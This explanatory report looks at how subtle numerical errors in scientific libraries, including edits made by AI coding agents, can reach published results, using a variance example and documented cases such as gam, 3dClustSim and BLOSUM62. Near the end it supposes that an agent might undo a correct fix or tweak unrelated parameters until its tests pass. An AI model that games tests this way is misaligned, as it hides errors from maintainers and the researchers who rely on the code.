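# Subtle correctness risks from AI changes to widely used scientific libraries

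## How a change to a scientific library reaches published results

A scientific library is a shared package of numerical, statistical or data-processing routines that other research code calls. NumPy gives Python programmers arrays and basic arithmetic, SciPy adds statistics, optimisation and special functions, and LAPACK, a set of routines in C and Fortran, performs much of the underlying linear algebra. Di Franco, Guo and Rubio-González (2017), in *A Comprehensive Study of Real-World Numerical Bug Characteristics*, note that pandas, scikit-learn and TensorFlow all rely on such libraries for their calculations, and that the statistical language R builds them in. A biologist who uses pandas to average a column of measurements may never have heard of the library that does the arithmetic.

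People have always edited scientific library code by hand, and have always made mistakes in it. Developers now also use coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run a code base and revise their own edits, to repair, speed up, translate and extend packages. An edit by a person or an agent can look right and pass every test the project runs, yet still make the code return wrong numbers.

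### From edit to paper

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a statistics package computes the sample variance, the usual measure of how widely data spread around their mean, by reading the data twice. To make the routine faster, a contributor has a coding agent rewrite it to read the data once. The edit is about six lines long.

The contributor is the first person who could catch a mistake. SciPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and to understand and be able to explain what they submit, and it forbids them from letting an agent submit code on its own. These rules help against code that nobody has read, but they help less against subtle errors, because a person can understand six lines of algebra without knowing how they behave on data nobody has tried.

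The contributor then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project reviews before accepting it. At NumPy, every update to a pull request triggers automated services that build the code, run the tests, measure how much of the code the tests exercise and check the coding style. The tests compare the routine's output with expected answers, within a set tolerance, on inputs chosen in advance, so they don't catch an error that appears only on other inputs.

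Human reviewers then check the change. At NumPy they review every developer's code, including that of veterans, and comment on implementation, documentation and style. In the variance routine they would see a formula familiar from statistics courses. A reviewer trained in numerical analysis would probably question it, but one without that training would check the algebra, find it correct and move on. Under NumPy's *Reviewer guidelines*, a satisfied reviewer marks the change as approved, and a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes and publish releases, can merge it.

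Between the merge and the next release, developers of other packages can try the new version, and this works for some changes. *NEP 23 — Backwards compatibility and deprecation policy* (Gommers, 2018) describes how NumPy's developers decided to stop people from using non-integers as array indices. They put the change into the development version before release 1.8.0, saw in pre-release testing that it would break many libraries, withdrew it, and restored it in 1.11.0 after those libraries had had time to adapt. The change also exposed real bugs in SciPy and scikit-learn. A draft of the policy, circulated on the NumPy mailing list as *updated backwards compatibility and deprecation policy NEP*, also suggests testing prominent dependent libraries against a build that contains the proposed change. But the indexing change caused obvious failures, whereas a variance that is wrong in some cases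 breaks another package's tests only if those tests happen to include such a case.

After release, the package reaches researchers as a dependency, meaning a package that their own code or another package needs to run. Installation software usually fetches it without anyone choosing it by name. Hardly anybody checks the code at this stage. Gommers advises NumPy's developers to assume that most users do not read the mailing list, do not notice warnings about coming changes, and sometimes wait more than a year or two before upgrading. So a faulty routine may first run on data that trigger the fault long after its reviewers have forgotten it.

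The researcher who runs the analysis is in some ways the best placed to notice an error, since she knows roughly what the numbers should be, but she is also likely to suspect her own work first. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, observe that without an error message users may blame their own code, and may not suspect the library even once they see that something is wrong. Users do still find library errors. When Di Franco and colleagues examined 269 numerical bugs in five libraries, they saw that users had discovered most of the faults in mathematical logic, by noticing a wrong result in their work and comparing it with another program's answer. Often they seemed to hit on the revealing input "almost by chance". A sample of bug reports leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to count them.

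Co-authors and referees are the last to review a result before publication. They can judge whether a standard deviation in a table is plausible, but they usually can't check which formula produced it. The manuscript will include the package's name and perhaps a version number, but rarely the formula the package uses.

### Floating-point numbers, rounding and cancellation

The variance routine could fail because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point number is stored much like scientific notation, as a string of significant digits multiplied by a power of the base. Most scientific code uses double precision, a format that gives each number 64 bits and keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. This format can represent only finitely many numbers, so almost every real number falls between two of them, and the computer rounds it to the nearer one. Goldberg (1991)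 explains in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that even 0.1 falls between two, because its binary expansion never ends.

The gaps between neighbouring double-precision numbers grow with the size of the numbers. From 2^k up to 2^(k+1), the gap is 2^(k−52). It is about 2 × 10^−16 near 1, about 10^−7 near a billion, and 128 near 10^18, so 10^18 and 10^18 + 50 are stored as the same number.

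One consequence is that the order of additions can change the sum, which it never does in school algebra. At 10^16, the gap between representable numbers is 2, so 10^16 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds back to 10^16. Adding another 1 gives 10^16 again. If the two 1s are added to each other first, the result is exactly 10^16 + 2.

A worse problem arises when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that have already been rounded. Goldberg gives an example in three-digit decimal arithmetic, using the quantity b² − 4ac from the quadratic formula. With b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, the exact answer is 0.0292. But b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac rounds to 11.1, so the computed difference is 0.1, more than three times too large. The subtraction itself is exact, but it cancels the leading digits on which the two numbers agree and leaves the digits that earlier rounding made inaccurate.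 Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation. The same subtraction is harmless when its inputs carry no rounding error.

### A faster variance that passes its test

Here are the two ways of computing the sample variance s² of n values x with mean m.

Two-pass: s² = Σ(x − m)² / (n − 1)

One-pass: s² = (Σx² − (Σx)²/n) / (n − 1)

The two-pass formula for variance reads the data twice, first to compute the mean and then to compute the deviations from it. The one-pass formula keeps two running totals, one of the values and one of their squares, and combines them at the end. In exact arithmetic, the two formulas always give the same result.

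Suppose the project's test uses the values 4, 7, 13 and 16. Their mean is 10, and their deviations from it are −6, −3, 3 and 6. The squared deviations add up to 90, so the sample variance is 90/3 = 30. The one-pass formula uses the sum of the values, 40, and the sum of their squares, 490. It gives (490 − 40²/4)/3 = 90/3 = 30 as well, so the test passes.

Adding 10^9 to every value does not change the scatter, so the variance is still 30. The two-pass formula still returns 30 because it computes the mean (1,000,000,010) and all four deviations exactly. The one-pass formula has to square numbers near a billion.

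| Quantity | Exact value | Gap at that size | Value the computer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10^9 + 4)² | 1,000,000,008,000,000,016 | 128 | 1,000,000,008,000,000,000 |
| (10^9 + 7)² | 1,000,000,014,000,000,049 | 128 | 1,000,000,014,000,000,000 |
| (10^9 + 13)² | 1,000,000,026,000,000,169 | 128 | 1,000,000,026,000,000,128 |
| (10^9 + 16)² | 1,000,000,032,000,000,256 | 128 | 1,000,000,032,000,000,256 |
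| Sum of the squares | 4,000,000,080,000,000,490 | 512 | 4,000,000,080,000,000,000 |
| Square of the sum | 16,000,000,320,000,001,600 | 2,048 | 16,000,000,320,000,002,048 |
| Square of the sum, divided by 4 | 4,000,000,080,000,000,400 | 512 | 4,000,000,080,000,000,512 |

Rounding removes the final digits of the sum of squares in two steps. After three values the running total ends in 128, but representable numbers are by then 512 apart, so it rounds down to end in 000. Adding the fourth value makes it end in 256, exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down again. The last step subtracts a number ending in 512 from an otherwise identical number ending in 000. The result is −512, which divided by 3 gives about −170.7.

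A variance cannot be negative, because it is an average of squares. The subtraction could not have returned the correct difference, 90, because at this size it can return only multiples of 512. If the same four values arrive in reverse order, the rounding ties go the other way and the one-pass formula returns exactly 0.

*Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance* (Chan, Golub and Leveque, 1983) gives bounds on the rounding error of the one-pass and two-pass formulas. The bounds depend on the number of values N, the relative rounding error u, which is about 10^−16 in double precision, and a condition number κ, which is roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation when the data are far from zero. Ignoring small constants, the relative error can reach Nκ²u with the one-pass formula but stays within Nu + N²κ²u² with the two-pass formula. For the values 4, 7, 13 and 16, κ is about 2.3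 and the one-pass bound is about 2 × 10^−15, which is too small for any sensible test to detect. Adding a billion to each value raises κ to about 2 × 10^8 and the one-pass bound to close to 20, or 2,000 per cent, while the two-pass bound is still only about 10^−14.

This example is hypothetical, but the speed-up is plausible. Chan and colleagues note that statistics textbooks often suggest the one-pass formula, and it is useful when the data do not fit in memory or arrive one at a time. Safer one-pass methods update the mean and the sum of squared deviations together with each value, but they require more arithmetic, about 4N multiplications and 3N additions, compared with N and 2N for the textbook formula. Data that cause trouble for that formula are not unusual. Timestamps in seconds since 1970 are now near 1.8 billion, and a researcher may well want the variance of a few that are seconds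 apart.

A variance of −170.7 is obviously wrong, and Chan and colleagues call a negative result "a blessing in disguise" because it alerts the programmer. With 10^8 added instead of 10^9, the one-pass formula returns 29.33 where the answer is 30, an error of about 2 per cent that would be hard to spot in a table. Some code also deliberately removes the warning sign. Flax (2024), a library for building neural networks, uses the one-pass formula by default in its normalisation layers and replaces any negative variance with zero so that later steps do not fail. Its source code describes the formula as "faster, but less numerically stable". This documented trade-off may be a good one for neural networks, whose inputs are seldom so far from zero, but the same two lines copied into a general statistics routine would turn −170.7 into 0 without warning.

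### What counts as a silent error

A silent error is a wrong result that comes with no crash, warning or obviously absurd value. A defect is the fault in the code that causes it, and can be there for years before the error occurs. For example, the one-pass variance routine is defective from the day it is merged, but it causes a silent error only when somebody gives it data with a large mean and a small spread.

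A crash delays a researcher but shows that something went wrong, which is why Gommers lists among NumPy's principles that a possible incorrect result is worse than an error or even a crash. In the sample that Di Franco and colleagues collected, 77 per cent of the numerical bugs produced wrong results, 13 per cent caused crashes and 10 per cent caused poor performance. The balance is different on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, counted wrong results in 45.1 per cent of 397 cases and error messages in 45.6 per cent. Error messages were this common largely because GPU libraries often lack support for a data type or an operation. Some wrong results are also easy to notice, such as a variance of −170.7, because a variance cannot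 be negative.

It is harder to say which rounding differences matter. Two correct programs, or one program on two machines, will often disagree in the fifteenth digit, and no finding depends on that. Yet Rathnasuriya and colleagues show the same long sum coming out as 799.969 on an ordinary processor and 794.618 on a graphics processor, a gap of about 0.7 per cent caused only by rounding and the order of additions. Di Franco and colleagues describe a NumPy array of a million single-precision entries, all equal to about 132.00005, for which NumPy gave a mean of 133.97, outside the range of the data. Some developers argued that a more precise running total would take too much computation, and the project closed the report without a fix. Whether a difference is harmless depends on what the researcher does with the number, so a library's developers cannot decide this for everyone in advance.

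Developers also change results on purpose. In the release notes for version 2.0.0, NumPy's developers say that most incompatible changes give a clear error message, but that this wasn't possible for some changes in behaviour, and they refer users to the documentation for those. A researcher who skips the notes may get a different number without any warning, which affects her paper as much as an accidental change would. Still, the new behaviour is intended and documented, so it is not a defect, and anyone who wants to trace the difference can.

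Misuse of a correct function also falls outside the definition. NumPy's variance function divides by n by default, so for 4, 7, 13 and 16 it returns 22.5. If a researcher reports that as the sample variance, which is 30, her paper is wrong even though the library has no defect. Separating misuse from defects takes work in practice. Tambon and colleagues started from 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the main programming interface of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They counted a report only if the developers had acknowledged a real bug, someone could reproduce it, the program kept running and a fix existed. Two of the last 83 candidates turned out to be users' mistakes, and the final count was 77.

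*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) defines silent bugs more broadly, including code that merely runs too slowly, and sorts them into nine categories. More usefully, it points out that no universal check can reliably catch them all, whereas a crash looks the same whatever caused it. Detecting a wrong gradient, for example, takes a different kind of comparison from detecting a disagreement between two processors.

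### Five kinds of change

The change to the variance routine swaps one formula for an algebraic equivalent. Edits to scientific libraries can go wrong in other ordinary ways.

- An altered default changes the result of every call that left the setting unstated. NumPy's sorting function for masked arrays (arrays with some entries marked as invalid) by default treated the whole array as one long list, although its documentation promised a sort along the last dimension. As Gommers recounts, the developers planned to change the default and had the function warn users first. Without the warning, old scripts would simply have started to return a different ordering.
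- Reordered arithmetic can lose digits that the old order kept. Di Franco and colleagues describe a SciPy function whose developers cured a loss of precision by splitting one expression into separate steps, to force the order of calculation. Anyone who later tidied those steps back into one line could bring the error back.
- A simplified special case drops a check that looked redundant. NumPy once gave −2 as the maximum of −1, "not a number" and −2, because any comparison with "not a number" counts as false. The fix was an explicit check, which costs a little time and so makes a tempting target for someone who is speeding up the code.
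- Translation to another language can carry over the text of a program and miss its conventions. One contributor had an AI model translate Matlab code into Python and submitted the result to SciPy, the case that started the forum discussion *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*. Matlab counts positions from 1 and Python from 0, and Matlab's variance function divides by n − 1 where NumPy's divides by n.
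- A new method can be sound in itself and break an assumption elsewhere in the package. *Refinement type contracts for verification of scientific investigative software* (2019) reports such a case in PyDDM, a package for modelling how people and animals make decisions. One part of the code relied on a property that intuitively had to hold, and it stopped holding when the developers upgraded the numerical algorithm. The fault would have slightly affected scientific results, and would have been very hard to find without a tool that checked the assumption as the program ran.

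Programmers made all five kinds of mistake long before AI models could write code. AI could change how many of these errors occur, what kind they are, or how likely someone is to detect them. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per edit than a person could still leave more silent errors if it makes many more edits, or if its mistakes are the kind reviewers tend to miss. It could also leave fewer if developers use it to find existing defects.

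## Software errors that altered published findings

Silent errors made by human programmers have already changed published results in epidemiology, brain imaging, chemistry, planetary science and molecular biology. In the best-documented cases, researchers later described the error, how it changed the results and how they found it.

### A default setting that stopped too early

Epidemiologists in the 1990s wanted to know whether more people die on days when the air is dirtier. The effect is small, and heat, cold and influenza also change the daily number of deaths, so researchers have to adjust for weather and season. Many of them did this with gam, a function in the commercial statistics program S-Plus. It fits a generalised additive model, which in a simple version for one city is:

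log(expected deaths) = α + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(time) + day of the week

PM10 is the concentration of airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, and s₁ and s₂ are smooth curves that the program fits to the data. The researchers wanted to estimate β, the effect of the pollution.

Because no formula yields all the terms of a generalized additive model at once, the program estimates each term in turn while holding the others fixed. It repeats this cycle until the estimates change by less than a set threshold or it reaches a set number of rounds. Users can adjust both limits, which defaulted to 0.001 and 10 in S-Plus version 3.4. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002) showed in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* that, with these defaults, the program could stop while its estimates were still far from the solution.

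The last step can be small even when the estimate is still far from the solution. If each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, a step of 0.001 leaves 0.009. Progress is slow when the terms overlap, as they do here because pollution varies with season and weather. The curves for season and weather both start at zero, so the first estimate of β probably includes some of their effect, which later rounds remove. That would explain why the error was upward. In Pittsburgh, a deliberately weaker adjustment for season raised the estimated effect from 0.51 to 0.73 per cent.

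To measure the bias, Dominici and colleagues used eight years of Pittsburgh records to generate 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths in which 10 extra micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre raised mortality by 0.51 per cent. With the default settings, gam overestimated this effect by 36 per cent on average, and by 42 per cent with a second type of smooth curve. With a threshold of 10^−15 and up to 1,000 rounds, the bias fell from 36 to 7 per cent. A simpler regression with a fixed form for the curves had a bias of 2 per cent. The percentage error was larger when the true effect was smaller, which was a problem because the field studies small effects.

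The same group had published a combined estimate for the 90 largest US cities, a 0.41 per cent rise in deaths for each 10 micrograms. Strict settings reduced it to 0.27 per cent, and the simpler regression gave 0.21. The drop from 0.41 to 0.27 is nearly three times the original standard error of 0.05, so the stated uncertainty did not indicate a problem this large. The link between pollution and death remained in every version. Legitimate choices also affect the estimate, and adjusting less for season raised the simpler regression's figure from 0.21 to 0.31. But a researcher makes that choice knowingly and can report it, whereas Dominici and colleagues say that accepting gam's defaults was standard practice in the field.

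Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) recount in *New Problems for an Old Design* that they found the problem while testing how sensitive their results were to details of the model. By then gam had been popular for about seven years. Ramsay and colleagues had meanwhile found a second fault. When gam calculated the uncertainty of β, it treated the smooth curves as straight lines, which made the standard errors too small. Samet and colleagues say that this second fault didn't affect estimates pooled over many cities, because the pooling method compensated for it, but studies of a single city lacked that compensation.

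The discovery came while the US Environmental Protection Agency was finishing a review of its limits on particle pollution. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, report that the discovery delayed the review, and that officials identified nearly 40 published articles and asked the investigators to reanalyse their data by other methods. A special panel reviewed the new results. S-Plus version 6.1 tightened the threshold to 10^−7 and allowed 30 rounds. Dominici and her colleagues also wrote an extended function, gam.exact, that calculates the standard errors correctly.

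It is debatable whether the default was a defect. The function worked as configured, and users could have changed the settings, but almost none had a reason to. The program returned a precise-looking number either way.

### A coding fault inside a larger statistical problem

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity in many thousands of small cubes called voxels. Testing each voxel separately produces a lot of false positives, so researchers usually look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that all pass a cut-off called the cluster-defining threshold. They report a cluster only if it is bigger than chance would readily produce. If there is no real effect anywhere in the brain, this procedure should report a false cluster in only 5 per cent of studies.

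3dClustSim, a program in the AFNI brain-imaging package, calculates how big a cluster has to be to count as statistically significant. It simulates random noise, smooths it much as researchers smooth their scans, and records the clusters that appear by chance. The smoothing step weakened the noise near the boundary of the simulated volume, so the program underestimated how often chance produces a cluster of a given size and reported p-values that were too low. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson described the 15-year-old bug in a preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015). AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015, while the three were still writing the preprint.

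Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson found a bug in AFNI's 3dClustSim while testing the statistical methods in the main imaging packages. They analysed scans of people at rest as though those people had been doing a task, so any cluster they detected was a false positive. In some of these analyses AFNI did worse than the other packages, and they studied how 3dClustSim worked to find out why. In *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017), they say they could never have identified the bug if AFNI had not been open source.

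The fault caused less than half of the excess false positives. Fixing it reduced the false-positive rate from 31.0 to 27.1 per cent at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent at the stricter threshold of 0.001. The target was 5 per cent, so the fault accounts for about 4 of the 26 excess percentage points in the first case and about 3 of 6.5 in the second.

Most of the rest came from assumptions about noise. Standard cluster methods assume that the correlation between voxels falls quickly with distance and that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain. Real scans violate both assumptions, so even a correct implementation gives p-values that are too low. With the looser threshold, some analyses produced false clusters at least 50 per cent of the time. Eklund and colleagues regretted that several media outlets had focused on the bug.

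Press reports also repeated a number from their main paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), which said that the results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. That was roughly the size of the whole literature. Nichols soon published a better estimate on his group's blog, in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He multiplied the total by a series of proportions, which he took from surveys of published papers:

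- 40,000 papers × 0.80 with original data × 0.59 that corrected for multiple testing × 0.79 that used cluster inference ≈ 15,000
- 15,000 × 0.24 with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser ≈ 3,500

Nichols called the calculation "rough-and-ready" and added that even the 3,500 papers were not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would still be significant with an unbiased p-value. The journal at first refused to print a correction, on the grounds that the error was one of interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple testing, which is arguably a bigger problem than either the bug or the threshold.

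The code fault alone could have affected even fewer papers. In the sample of 480 studies behind Nichols's last step, 57 (12 per cent) had used AFNI, which implies roughly 1,800 papers if the sample is typical. The true number could be higher or lower, because not all AFNI users relied on 3dClustSim, and some people who did the rest of their analysis in another package used it for this one step. According to a commentary on Stanford's reproducibility website, the tool may have attracted them precisely because it gave "better results". If so, the fault helped the tool gain users by making it find more significant clusters. The commentary adds that nobody can tell whether the fault affected a given paper unless the paper states the software version.

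Researchers still dispute how serious the wider failure was. AFNI's developers, in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they focused on the worst error rates, and Eklund and colleagues conceded that their headline figure of 70 per cent gave too pessimistic a picture. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster inference fails only with a low threshold, and that specialists already knew this. In his own summary, however, Nichols reported error rates almost always above 5 per cent, even at the stricter threshold of 0.001.

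*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that users of FSL, another of the main packages, mostly still used the program's default threshold of 0.01. About 23 per cent used 0.001 or stricter, compared with 20 per cent in an earlier survey.

### A script that depended on the order of files

Chemists often work out a molecule's structure by comparing its measured nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals, called chemical shifts, with shifts calculated for each candidate structure. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, or conformers, so the calculation must average over them, giving low-energy shapes more weight. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a protocol with Python scripts that do this averaging.

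For each conformer, one script read the energy from one file and the shifts from another. It listed the two sets of files using glob, a standard Python function that returns file names in whatever order the operating system supplies, and then matched them by position. The pairs were correct when both lists came back in the same order, but otherwise the script could weight one conformer's shifts by another conformer's energy.

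Suppose, for illustration, that a molecule has two conformers, and that a certain carbon atom has a chemical shift of 170 parts per million (ppm) in the first and 174 ppm in the second. If the first conformer is lower in energy by 1 kilocalorie per mole, about 84 per cent of the molecules take that shape at room temperature, and the average shift is 170.6 ppm. Swapping the energies changes the average to 173.4 ppm. Both values are reasonable for a carbon atom, and the script gives no warning.

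The error in the real case was smaller. Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaiʻi was studying compounds from cyanobacteria, and a graduate student, Yuheng Luo, set out to verify the group's calculations. His numbers didn't match, according to Bender's 2019 Motherboard article *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, and the students then noticed that different computers gave different answers. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* lists the correct value of 173.2 on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, 172.7 on macOS Mojave and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. Chemistry World points out that errors elsewhere could be larger, since the script can mismatch any two conformers. Each of Williams's compounds had eight variants that are barely distinguishable by NMR, so even half a part per million might matter for them.

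The script was the same on both versions of macOS, so a chemist who upgraded her laptop could have gone from right answers to wrong ones without changing the code. Willoughby said the scripts had worked properly when he wrote them because the operating system did the sorting.

Willoughby, Luo and Sun (2019) fixed *nmr-data_compilation.py* by adding one line that sorts the file names and a function that checks whether the files match. If they don't, the script now stops with a message. According to the file header, the original dates from August 2013 and the fix from August 2019, so the fault lasted six years. The journal that published the protocol printed an *Addendum* (2020) the following July.

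Nobody knows how many structures the script got wrong. Bender counted 158 papers that cited the protocol, but not all of them necessarily used the script. One chemist who had cited the protocol told her that his group never ran the script. Williams and his colleagues noted that papers rarely mention the operating system, so readers cannot tell from the published record which results are doubtful.

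In *Deterministic globbing*, Bucher (2019) proposed that Python's glob should always return sorted names. Raymond Hettinger, another Python developer, objected that sorting would only "thinly" hide the weakness, because adding or renaming a file would still break the pairing. Nathaniel Smith replied that the chemists had tested their code thoroughly on their own system, and that sorting took at most about 4 per cent more processor time. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, closed the proposal. According to a thread on Python's forum, named *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* after the article, the documentation has stated explicitly since 2016 that the order depends on the platform. The chemists' script was written in 2013, before the documentation included this explicit statement.

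### When the corrected code did worse

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a climate model of Mars that simulates how water moves between the planet's surface, vapour and ice clouds. Haberle and Kahre (2019), in *Documentation of the NASA/Ames Legacy Mars Global Climate Model*, set out its simulation of the present water cycle as a reference for later work. After publication, the team discovered a coding error. *Correcting a Radiation Code Error* explains that the model had calculated the infrared opacity of water-ice clouds, a measure of how strongly they absorb heat radiation, at about half its proper value.

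Correcting the opacity made the simulation worse. The clouds now had a stronger effect on infrared radiation, and the model produced a Mars that was too wet and too cloudy. A likely explanation is that another inaccuracy in the model had offset the error. Climate models contain many quantities that nobody can measure directly, and developers adjust these until the output resembles the real planet. If they make these adjustments while the clouds absorb too little heat, the adjustments compensate for the mistake. Agreement with observations is then weak evidence that the code is right. The team reported the error by 2021, about two years after the paper, although it may have been in the code for much longer.

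The fifth case goes further, because the faulty output became a standard tool. Biologists who find a new protein search databases for related ones, and to do so they need a score for every possible replacement of one amino acid, the building block of proteins, by another. Henikoff and Henikoff (1992), in *Amino acid substitution matrices from protein blocks*, derived such scores from about 2,000 blocks of aligned sequences. Each score in their BLOSUM62 matrix compares how often two amino acids line up in related proteins with how often they would do so by chance:

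score = 2 × log₂(observed frequency ÷ frequency expected by chance), rounded to a whole number

A pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts scores 2, and one that occurs half as often scores −2. Some proteins appear in the database in many nearly identical copies, which would dominate the counts, so the program groups sequences that are at least 62 per cent identical and gives each group the weight of one sequence. A mistake in this grouping step made the program count some pairs too heavily and others too lightly, and some scores came out wrong after rounding.

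Mark Styczynski and colleagues noticed the error in the BLOSUM source code in 2008, while studying how the database had changed. A post on a Debian Linux mailing list, *The BLOSUM62 matrices have been buggy for 15 years* (2008), quotes their letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, which describes the published matrices as "quite different" from the intended ones. However, Hess, Keul and colleagues (2016) report in *Addressing inaccuracies in BLOSUM computation improves homology search performance* that RBLOSUM64, a matrix from the corrected code, was worse than BLOSUM62 at finding related proteins, by a statistically significant margin.

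Hess and colleagues found that the 2008 correction, which had made searches worse, was itself incomplete. When they corrected the program further, search performance improved. They also show that, with the original database, no score in BLOSUM62 or in the first correction differs by more than 1 from the score in their own version, though the gaps are much larger with newer databases. Differences of one unit could help some searches and harm others more or less by chance, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

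BLOSUM62 is wrong in that it doesn't follow the Henikoffs' stated method, but it was still a good matrix, because biologists want it to find related proteins and the method was only a means to that end. An air-pollution coefficient, by contrast, is supposed to describe something in the world, and no one benefits if it is a third too high. Both groups who corrected the matrix gave their versions new names, so a biologist who asks for BLOSUM62 still gets the scores that earlier papers used.

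### How the faults came to light

| Fault | Time before discovery | What exposed it | Could a reader of the code have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings of gam | About 7 years of wide use | Users varied the settings on their own data | The values, yes; the bias they caused, hardly |
| Edge effect in 3dClustSim | 15 years | Tests on scans with no real effect, then a study of the program | Yes, with a reason to look |
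| File order in the NMR script | 6 years | A second person got different numbers | Yes, if the reader knew how glob behaves |
| Cloud opacity in the Mars model | At least until after the 2019 paper | The model's own team found it | Probably, by checking the code against the physics |
| Clustering step in BLOSUM62 | About 15 years | Researchers read the code for another purpose | Yes, and they did |

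Only the BLOSUM error is known to have been found by reading alone. The two faults that lasted 15 years were both in programs whose source code was available to outsiders. Eklund and colleagues stress that open code made the discovery possible, but for 15 years either nobody looked at the code or nobody who did saw the problem.

In the other well-recorded cases, comparison with an outside result did more to expose the error. Luo compared his numbers with a colleague's. Eklund and colleagues used scans that should have shown no clusters, and Dominici and colleagues simulated deaths with an effect they had chosen. Finding the gam error practically required such a comparison. A reviewer would have thought the code's threshold of 0.001 sensible, as it is for many problems. They would have suspected a bias of a third only if they knew how small the pollution effect was and how closely pollution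 follows the seasons.

Default settings caused the gam error and contributed to the brain-imaging errors, where FSL's loose default threshold did more harm than AFNI's bug. Users are slow to change defaults. Most FSL users in the survey still used the default threshold in papers published the year after *Cluster failure* received press coverage.

### Errors that nobody has found

These five cases can show only a limited amount about silent errors in general, because someone found each fault, and each discovery needed favourable conditions. The air-pollution group had data from 90 cities and a reason to recheck its results repeatedly. The brain-imaging group had public scans and open code. Luo happened to use a different computer from his colleagues. A similar fault might never be found in a closed program that only one small field uses, with no rival program and no shared data.

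For the same reason, the recorded delays of roughly 6 to 15 years understate the typical delay for all silent errors. They cover only errors that people eventually caught. A fault from 2013 can be reported in a 2019 paper only if somebody finds it within six years. Faults of the same age that take 20 years to find have not been recorded yet, and some faults will never be found.

A software error can be reported and still receive little attention. Discover's *Cluster Failure* points out that Eklund and his colleagues had published quite similar findings years before 2016, but few people noticed until a prominent journal printed them with an alarming number. Researchers are also more likely to check a result that disappoints them than one that pleases them, so users may investigate a fault that hides real effects but have less reason to investigate one that produces extra significant clusters,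 as the fault in 3dClustSim did.

### What carries over to AI-written changes

A convergence threshold of 0.001 biases the estimate by the same amount whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Either way, once the package is released, researchers, referees and readers have to catch its faults, and in these cases they missed errors for years. There is no obvious reason to expect them to notice a similar fault from a coding agent sooner.

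These cases are a poorer guide to the risks of editing existing code, because the gam defaults, the NMR script and the BLOSUM program seem to have been faulty from the start. When a coding agent speeds up or translates a working routine, the old version is still available, and anyone can run both on the same data. The epidemiologists in 2002 had no earlier correct version to compare against. The comparison is less helpful when the agent is repairing a fault, because the outputs should then differ and somebody has to decide which is right.

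The Mars model shows how that decision can go wrong. Suppose an agent corrects the faulty opacity, and a test comparing the simulated water cycle with observations then fails. An agent that works until its tests pass might undo the correction or adjust some unrelated quantity until the clouds thin out again, as might a person under deadline. The BLOSUM program poses the opposite problem, because repairing it to match the published method would change database searches everywhere, and the first such repair made them slightly worse.

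Suppose an agent removes a sort from a library function to make it faster. If the function's documentation never specified an order, the change is legitimate, and the library's own tests might well pass. But every script that relied on the sorted order, as the NMR script did with glob, could then start to mix up its data.

Five case reports cannot show how many faults human programmers leave per thousand edits, so they provide no baseline for judging coding agents. They also contain no evidence about which mistakes agents tend to make. They do suggest that agents could be useful for reviewing old code. People overlooked the faults in BLOSUM and 3dClustSim for about 15 years largely because few had a reason to read the code closely, and an agent can do that cheaply at any time. If an agent had spotted the weakened noise at the edges in 2005, brain imaging studies would have avoided ten years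 of slightly wrong cluster sizes. The agent would probably have missed the larger problem, because the flawed assumptions about noise were part of the method the programmers meant to implement.

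## How far a faulty release spreads, and whether repeating an analysis reveals it

A faulty release of NumPy could reach far more researchers than the chemists' script did, but nobody knows how many. Researchers often don't name the software behind their results, and they are least likely to name the basic libraries that software depends on. Attempts to count users from the text of papers, lists of dependencies and the code that authors share have produced very different results.

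### Counting a library's users

The obvious way to estimate how widely a library is used is to search papers for its name. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, built a dataset this way, using a machine-learning model to find software names in the full text of about 20 million articles. *Biomedical open source software* (Brown, Druskat and colleagues, 2024) used mentions from 2.4 million biomedical papers. DESeq2, an R package that compares gene activity between groups of samples, had 21,257 mentions, while SciPy had 1,318 and NumPy only 962.

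NumPy surely has more than a twentieth of DESeq2's users. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, looked at code instead of text. They collected Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its output and the author's notes, from repositories that biomedical papers link to. About two thirds of the Python notebooks they could analyse (13,521 of roughly 20,700) imported NumPy. People who share Python notebooks are not typical biomedical authors, so this proportion doesn't apply to the whole field, but it suggests that most people who use NumPy never mention it.

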